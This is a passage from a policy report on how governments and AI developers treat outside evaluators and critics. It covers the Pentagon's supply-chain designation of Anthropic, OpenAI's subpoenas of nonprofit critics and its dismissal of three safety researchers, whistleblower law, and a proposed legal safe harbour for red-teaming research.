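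A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack as a replacement, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models instead. An unnamed White House official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and should reach a consensus among themselves.

METR doesn't seem to have lost any work because of the label so far. Anthropic gave it employee-level access a month later, and OpenAI included METR in its November pilots. Those were the companies' decisions, but if the FRONTIER Act passed, a Commerce Department official who believed in a Doomer Industrial Complex could refuse an evaluator the licence it would need to verify the largest developers' safeguards.

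The "doomer" label had already come up in a policy decision. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI just after speaking to Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He said publicly that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes an unnamed source using the phrase "just something doomers wanted". The order he signed in June gave the government less time with new models than an earlier draft reportedly did. The public record doesn't show whether complaints about doomers contributed to the change.

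### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was director of CAISI for only a few days in April 2026, while Anthropic was suing the administration.

A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department's spokesman praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Fall.

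Other unnamed sources give a different account. Hindustan Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign after he had started leading the centre, and that some officials thought this stemmed from the feud with Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic.

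If the Post is right, the administration had a legitimate concern but chose a poor remedy. The director of CAISI oversees tests of Anthropic's models, and a director who had recently worked at Anthropic might own shares in the company or want to go back. But he could have sold any shares and left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. Removing him makes more sense if officials thought that having worked at Anthropic made him an opponent.

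This is the clearest sign that someone may have lost a job in AI testing because of a label. No one has reported that the White House objected to any of his findings, and he had hardly had time to produce any. So far, the evidence for the motive comes only from anonymous sources, and the Commerce Department has not confirmed it.

The removal may also discourage other candidates, because anyone who leaves a leading developer for CAISI now has to consider that a dispute between the White House and their former employer could end the job within a week.

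### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

The quarrel began over Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

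On 26 February 2026, as the talks were failing, Amodei (2026) stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that he supported using AI to defend the United States. The next day Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm" the military.

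In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Officials usually reserve this designation for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

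The government argues that soldiers need to know what their equipment will do. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped it from performing some tasks government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The court's opinion, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, describes the "alarm" this caused at the Pentagon and at the contractor that supplied the software. They worried that Anthropic might make Claude stop working and put lives at risk.

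Any government could reasonably refuse to buy on those terms. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, and the designation went well beyond that. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, though OpenAI did accept "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. If the Pentagon could accept those limits, it is harder to see why it had to treat Anthropic as a security threat as well as an unsuitable supplier.

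Mitchell also cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April. The 180 days had not run out, so this use may not have violated the order, but it suggests that some security officials still trusted the company's products.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which disagreed.

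| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2–1 |
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" that engages in sabotage or subversion | "Any person", even without a bad motive |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
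| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation set aside | 25 September 2026: designation upheld |
| Effect | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | Exclusion remains in force |

In California, Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government and had no real basis to think that it would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes this part of her decision.

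The appeals court in Washington read the other law, FASCSA, more broadly. It covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it. He pointed to tasks Claude had refused. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved those refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

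Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's ruling, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

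On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

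The exclusion applies in the meantime, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating it as an active requirement, regardless of what happened in California.

Anthropic would probably have lost the contract even if nobody at the Pentagon had heard of effective altruism, because it refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. The effective altruism label matters more in explaining the size of the penalty. Hegseth's words in February and the breadth of the ban support Lin's view that Hegseth also wanted to punish the company, and the appeals court's reason for the exclusion doesn't rule that out.

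The Washington ruling matters mainly for evaluators that also build software. FASCSA covers information technology that the government buys, so the ruling poses little risk to an organisation that only writes reports. But suppose a nonprofit supplies the Pentagon with a tool that monitors AI agents, and insists on a setting that prevents its use for selecting targets. If the ruling stands, a defense secretary could call that setting a supply-chain risk without claiming that the nonprofit meant any harm. If the nonprofit had criticised him in public, he could say that he objected only to the setting.

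### What happened to researchers who studied online platforms

AI evaluation is a new field. Researchers who studied false information on social media went through the same three steps a few years earlier, and their cases show the harm the last step can do.

The Stanford Internet Observatory was a small university research centre. During the 2020 election it helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some posts to the platforms. According to the partnership's report, the platforms acted on 35% of the links it sent them, mostly by adding a label, and removed 13%. The partnership also worked with a federal cybersecurity agency.

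Republicans in Congress called this censorship. In 2023 a House committee chaired by Jim Jordan subpoenaed Stanford's records and accused the partnership of helping the government suppress conservative speech. Activists sued some of the researchers. The committee raised a serious question, because the First Amendment would mean little if officials could get a university to do what they may not do themselves. But the platforms left up most of the reported posts without taking any action, which suggests that the researchers did not control the platforms' decisions. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a related case, Murthy v. Missouri, had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether anyone had been censored.

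By then the observatory was shrinking. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left his post, and in June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford had let the contracts of other leading staff lapse and had spent millions of dollars on legal costs. Jordan celebrated on X. Stanford denied dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure, and said the original grants were running out and work on child safety would continue. Outside pressure and expiring grants may both have contributed, since donors and universities have less reason to renew a project that keeps drawing subpoenas.

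Stanford is one of the richest universities in the world. A legal bill of $2 million would have used up about 15% of the contributions METR received in 2024, even if it had won every case.

The State Department went further on 23 December 2025, when it imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American views.

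Officials had a more specific complaint about Breton than about some of the others. In 2024, before Elon Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton wrote to Musk to remind him of the platform's duties under European law. Americans could reasonably object to a foreign official doing that. The campaigners, who held no such office, published research, lobbied advertisers and reported posts, as American groups do.

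Ahmed was a permanent US resident, so he faced deportation as well as a travel ban. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him. His organisation had also published a study in August 2025 in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT for advice on drugs, dieting and self-harm. The State Department's complaint was about social media, but it could use the same power against a foreign group that tests chatbots. Apollo Research, for example, began in London, and its staff can't work in OpenAI's San Francisco offices if they can't enter the country.

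### A milder case in Britain

In 2023 the organisers of a British government conference on chemical weapons withdrew an invitation to Dan Kaszeta, an expert in the field, to speak there. They did so after officials, following government guidance, checked his social media posts and found criticism of ministers.

Kaszeta was prevented from sharing what he knew about chemical weapons with people who needed it because of his opinions on other matters. Nobody claimed that he was wrong about chemical weapons. After he took legal action, the government apologised and withdrew the guidance.

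The case followed the same steps as the American ones but did much less damage. Kaszeta lost one speaking engagement, and he found out why by obtaining the officials' records about him. Burns has not been given a public explanation.

### How to tell scrutiny from hostility

Not every official who criticises an evaluator is hostile, and some of their objections are good. In June 2026, the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that Mythos was available to an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). This is a specific claim about a serious security problem, and investigators can check it. In the same article, an unnamed source close to the administration's thinking complained that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences", which no company should have to do to keep its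 products on sale.

Three questions help separate the two kinds of objection. Is the objection about a specific finding or tie? Would the official raise it against a friendly evaluator? Could the evaluator answer it by doing or showing something?

| Objection | Specific? | Applied equally? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investigator's spouse joined the board of OpenAI's foundation | Yes | It can be, since any evaluator could have such a tie | Yes, by giving future cases to someone else |
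| Burns used to work for Anthropic | Yes | Doubtful, since industry ties are common among White House advisers | Yes, but he seems to have had no chance |
| Claude might refuse an order in battle | Yes | Partly, since OpenAI also announced limits | Yes, with tests or new contract terms |
| Anthropic spreads fear to get rules it wants | Partly | Doubtful, since its rivals lobby too | Partly, because a company can't prove its sincerity |
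| "Americanism, not effective altruism" | No | No | No |

An official who distrusts METR because of its donors should distrust Accenture at least as much because of its business with Anthropic. If he attacks only METR, its funding probably isn't what bothers him.

The test is a guide to responding to an objection, but judging whether the objection is true still requires evidence. A hostile official can easily pass the first question by finding a real tie and using it as a pretext. A vague insult can also turn out to be right, as it would if someone proved that donors had told evaluators what to conclude.

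Evaluators should answer the specific part of an objection even when the rest is abuse. If an official calls METR a "doomer front" and also asks who funds it, METR can ignore the insult and answer the question.

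## How developers respond to critics, and what legal protection critics have

AI companies can harm critics without help from officials. A company can close the account of someone who tests its product, sue them, or demand their documents in a lawsuit against somebody else. It can also dismiss a critic who works there. Most of these actions harm the critic even if the company is in the wrong. Evaluators with an access agreement have a contract that defines what they may do, while everyone else has to rely on general law.

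| Response | Legal basis | Cost to the target, even if the company loses | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Terms of service | Access for all their other work, and fees already paid | An appeal, if the company offers one |
| Suing a tester | Breach of contract, computer-misuse law, copyright law | Lawyers' fees and months of work | State laws against lawsuits that punish speech |
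| Subpoena | Court rules that let each side demand relevant documents from outsiders | Lawyers' fees, and possibly the names of confidential contacts | Objecting, or asking a judge to cancel or narrow it |
| Dismissing an insider | Employment at will, confidentiality rules | Salary, unvested shares, reputation | Whistleblower laws |
| Suing an insider | Confidentiality agreement, trade-secret law | Lawyers' fees and the risk of large damages | Immunity for confidential reports to the government or a lawyer |

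### Account bans

Closing an account is the easiest of these responses because the company doesn't need to go to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done.

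An artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Midjourney also blocks credit cards and email addresses, which makes it hard to open a new account, and the lost fees soon add up to hundreds of dollars. Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

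Companies have a good reason to ban people who try to bypass their safeguards. A request for help with a pathogen looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or from someone who wants to make one. But a banned researcher also loses the use of the account for unrelated work. When Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies, they found evidence of an appeals process at only three.

### When does testing count as hacking?

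The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. For years, companies could argue that anyone who broke their terms of service had exceeded their authorisation.

The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to make in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court ruled, 6–3, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The test is whether the user is allowed to access the information (whether the "gates" are up or down), regardless of motive.

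Under the reasoning in Van Buren, someone with a valid account who asks a chatbot a forbidden question probably isn't hacking. But the court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to make access unauthorized, or whether that takes a technical barrier. A tester who gets banned and returns under another name has a weaker defence, and so does one who tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data. The ruling also doesn't prevent a company from suing for breach of contract.

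Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind private companies, and many AI tests are not about security in the usual sense. In 2024, OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to produce evidence for its copyright lawsuit.

Testers also risk liability under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a chatbot's safeguards might count as such measures. Damages can range from $200 to $2,500 per act. If a court counted each of 2,000 jailbreak attempts separately, the tester could owe between $400,000 and $5 million. That outcome is unlikely, but a university's lawyers may still advise against the testing.

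Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201. Researchers asked for one to cover red-teaming, the testing of AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the Justice Department supported the idea. The Librarian refused in October 2024, after the Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, such as account bans, rather than from section 1201. She thought the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

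The refusal left researchers without a clear answer on whether jailbreaking a chatbot breaks copyright law. The Register's reasoning suggests that much of this testing may not involve section 1201 at all. Where it does, an existing exemption for research into security flaws may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers.

### What Facebook and X did to their critics

Two earlier cases involving social media show what companies can do with these powers.

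Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. The company said the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to share it, and cited its duties under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order. The researchers replied that they were collecting information about advertisers, not private users. The FTC then told Facebook that the order did not bar it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

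Facebook's concern was understandable, since it had paid a $5 billion privacy penalty two years earlier. But the FTC's letter undermined its main excuse. Facebook did not sue the researchers, but it had already closed their accounts, which cut off their access to its tools for studying ads.

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 after the group published reports on hate speech on the platform. X said the group had scraped data in breach of the terms of service and had improperly obtained access to a monitoring tool, and that its reports had cost X at least tens of millions of dollars in advertising.

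Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on California's law against lawsuits that punish speech, which lets a defendant ask for early dismissal and recover its legal fees. He rejected the computer-misuse claim because X had not shown the technological harm that the CFAA requires. X appealed.

The campaigners won in the district court, but it took almost eight months, and a group with less money might have given in. Anti-SLAPP laws, such as California's, also vary from state to state and don't normally help someone who has been subpoenaed but not sued.

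### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. That August, OpenAI subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics. Particle News counts at least seven groups, six of which had no part in the lawsuit.

The seventh was Encode, an AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on California's SB 53. A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill, according to Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. It also wanted any documents on Musk's role in founding Encode and any communications with Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*).

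Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, describes a similar visit to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI. Johnston said OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about its restructuring. He said he would have been happy to tell the company that Musk wasn't funding him.

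OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode's support for Musk and its partly disclosed funding raised legitimate questions, and that subpoenas are a normal part of any lawsuit. According to The Decoder, he also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard practice. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

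OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was behind its critics. He was suing the company, he is extremely rich, and Encode had taken his side in court. But OpenAI could have found out by asking a few questions about the critics' funding and their contacts with Musk. Calvin's messages about a state bill and Johnston's conversations with journalists have much less to do with the lawsuit, and are what a company would want if it were trying to learn how its critics work.

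It doesn't follow that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, since lawyers often ask for more than they need and expect to bargain.

Encode refused to hand over anything in response to OpenAI's subpoena, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not replied. A lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, so the recipient has to pay for legal advice even to refuse. Calvin called it the "most stressful period of my professional life". Some of the groups reported that insurers had refused to cover them, according to Particle News. Being refused insurance could do more damage than the subpoena, because a small nonprofit without coverage may not be able to risk a lawsuit.

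Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's approach, which he said was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He thought Elon Musk wanted to harm OpenAI, but he also thought the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

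The fullest account of the dismissals is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

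The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They describe what OpenAI told them, and how they answer it, as follows:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
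| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake, and reported it |

Balesni and Korbak link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

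OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It said in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. It did not say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

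Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is understandable, because the researchers have given details and OpenAI has given almost none. But a company that had found a serious leak might also say little, to protect the secret and avoid being sued by the people it dismissed. Outsiders may never know which account is true, because the messages, by design, no longer exist.

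OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect the information it thought had leaked. Its rival Anthropic tells staff to share information with METR but makes an exception for model architectures, the same kind of secret. Anthropic's employees, however, know about the exception in advance. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors, and OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute with a short set of them. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo has such rules, though they are much stricter than Anthropic's.

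The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI brought in that November.

### Does whistleblower law cover talking to an evaluator?

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024). OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

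OpenAI had recently faced criticism for agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they disparaged the company, and it had said it would release former employees from them. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, credited the company for this but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). A year later, Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear whistleblower protections to California's governor.

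California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The employee may report this to:

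- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over the employee
- a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

A company may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

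SB 53 doesn't protect employees who report dangers to private evaluators or journalists. An OpenAI researcher would be protected for telling the attorney general about a dangerous flaw, but not for telling METR.

The dismissed researchers would therefore have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni said he discussed his worries about less transparent models with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak said he had raised concerns for months. They would still have to show that the danger they warned about met the law's standard and that their warnings contributed to their dismissal. A general worry about where the technology is heading might not be specific enough.

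A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and reports about security weaknesses as well as dangers to the public. A whistleblower who won a retaliation case could get their job back and double their lost pay. But this bill too would protect only reports made to the government, to Congress or inside the company, not reports to a private evaluator.

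One reasonable argument against protecting whistleblowers' reports to evaluators is that anyone can call themselves an evaluator, so an employee could pass secrets to a competitor's friend and claim to be a whistleblower. Legislators could solve this by protecting only reports to evaluators that a government has licensed or that the company has given access. Protecting reports to evaluators with company access is easier to defend, because the company has already decided to trust them with sensitive information.

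### The safe-harbour proposal

People outside the company can't use whistleblower law. Longpre and colleagues propose a two-part safe harbour for them, which companies would adopt voluntarily.

The legal part is a promise not to sue anyone who tests a released system in good faith and follows the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or reading their data, and usually keep the details secret for a set period, often 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" over this, which made their promises much less useful.

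A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing an account, so the technical part deals with bans. One option is for universities or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The other is for companies to let researchers appeal suspensions, ideally to an independent reviewer, and to restore the accounts of those who acted in good faith.

The proposed safe harbour has limits. A company can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges, and generating some images is illegal whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to offer protection of their own. The safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers any access beyond querying the public product.

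Longpre and colleagues argue that bad actors could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because the safe harbour depends on what people do. Someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack would have broken the rules and could not rely on the safe harbour when a court later examined the case.

Reviewing cases afterwards works well for the legal part, but less well for the technical part, because the model may have given dangerous help before the review. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for questions about pathogens. Fifty belong to researchers, and another 200 belong to people who falsely claim to be researchers. Four out of five claims are then false, and the company can't safely leave all 250 accounts open while it investigates. Approving researchers in advance solves this, but it causes some delay and excludes people whom no university will vouch for. Those drawbacks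 seem acceptable for the most dangerous subjects, while for bias or plagiarism an appeal afterwards should be enough.

OpenAI was the first to adopt part of the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours only for traditional security research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since run programmes that pay people to find jailbreaks, but the company chooses the testers and the subject. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. No leading developer appears to have adopted both parts of the proposal in full.

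Testers need somewhere to send their results, even if they are safe from lawsuits. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue that AI lags far behind software security in handling flaw reports. They want testers to use a standard report, and developers to accept reports about all kinds of flaws, with legal protection for those who send them. They also want a shared centre to pass each report to every company it concerns. A trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, but someone who finds one today may have to contact each company separately, and one of them may respond by closing that person's account.

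### Is there a chilling effect?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful testing, talking or publishing because they fear the consequences. Most of the evidence for a chilling effect in AI is testimony. Korbak said that colleagues at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Balesni wrote that they worried about searches of their personal phones, CNBC reported. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, by then a former OpenAI researcher, had already described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI (Fortune, 2024).

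These people know the company from the inside, but all of them are in dispute with it or critical of it, and Korbak and Balesni are repeating what others told them. No named current employee has confirmed their account. A chilling effect could explain this, but so could most employees thinking the dismissals were fair.

Longpre et al. gathered their evidence from informal discussions with colleagues. They heard that researchers waited for someone else to go first, shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, and chose milder subjects, such as text rather than images. They admit that their sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone who was deterred from the start. This could make the problem look smaller than it is. But they were also campaigning for a safe harbour, and some of them had experienced these problems themselves, which could make it look bigger.

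Surveys offer somewhat better evidence, though the best-known one is about social media. In 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers at Reuters' request. They reported about 100 studies of X that they had cancelled, suspended or moved to another platform, and most of the researchers feared a lawsuit. But X had also started charging high prices for its data, which would have ended many of these studies even without the fear of being sued. The researchers who responded were also probably those with the most to complain about.

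Measurements of behaviour are the strongest kind of evidence, but hardly any exist for AI. Outside AI, Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by almost 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. So people do avoid lawful activity when they think someone is watching. The effect on AI researchers could be smaller, because a researcher who stops testing gives up part of a career, while a reader who skips an article loses little.

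Other evidence suggests that critics carry on. Calvin spoke to the San Francisco Standard about his subpoena in September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. He held back much of the detail until after the signing, which he said was to keep attention on the bill. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT after being sued by X. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow down AI development, and guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff at leading developers. However, they signed before the dismissals, and examples of critics who spoke publicly can't show how many others were silenced.

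Some people have therefore probably held back, especially inside OpenAI, but nobody knows how many. OpenAI could find out more easily than anyone else by counting how many employees contacted outside evaluators through approved channels in the months before and after 1 October, and letting METR check the numbers. A sharp fall would be much better evidence than anything either side has produced so far, though it wouldn't prove that people were afraid, since some may have been waiting for clearer rules.

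## When hostility hardens and when cooperation returns

OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR in October 2026 and signed a new agreement with METR in November. Developers, evaluators and officials usually have to deal with each other again, whatever happened last time, so each must weigh what it could gain now against how the others will treat it later.

Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does. But if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Playing repeatedly gives them a reason to cooperate.

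### A factory and its regulator

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) applied this game to regulators, starting from two pollution cases in California. In one district, a company and the local agency agreed that the company would change its production process instead of installing the scrubber the law required. By Scholz's rough estimate, the change cut emissions by 100 tons a year and cost the company $2 million a year. In another district, a company fought a similar rule for years and then installed the smallest scrubber it legally could. The scrubber cut emissions by 75 tons at most and probably cost more than $3 million a year.

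Cooperation was better for both sides but also riskier. The company could have accepted the flexible deal and then cheated, which Scholz supposes would have cost it only $1 million and cut emissions by only 50 tons. The agency could have let the company pay for the new process and then demanded the scrubber anyway. Each side worried that the other would take advantage of it. The company sent formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only by phone.

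Scholz's solution is tit for tat. The regulator is flexible with a company until the company evades the rules, strict in the next round, and flexible again as soon as the company complies. With the payoffs in his example, a company does best to comply if it gives the next round at least half as much weight as the present one. He thought a typical company would give it about 80% as much, so cooperation doesn't depend on the company being public-spirited.

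The threat of punishment still matters. Scholz cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on price controls during the Second World War, that 20% of firms will obey any rule and 5% never will. The other 75% will obey if they believe the government will punish the 5%.

Some of the model's other results are less obvious:

- Getting tougher on companies that already cooperate can backfire. In one example, it raises the weight a company must give the future from 0.67 to 0.92, which few companies would do.
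- The size of the fine matters less than the difference between how the regulator treats cooperative and evasive companies. Letting cooperative ones reach the same goal 10% more cheaply lowers the required weight from 0.67 to 0.23.
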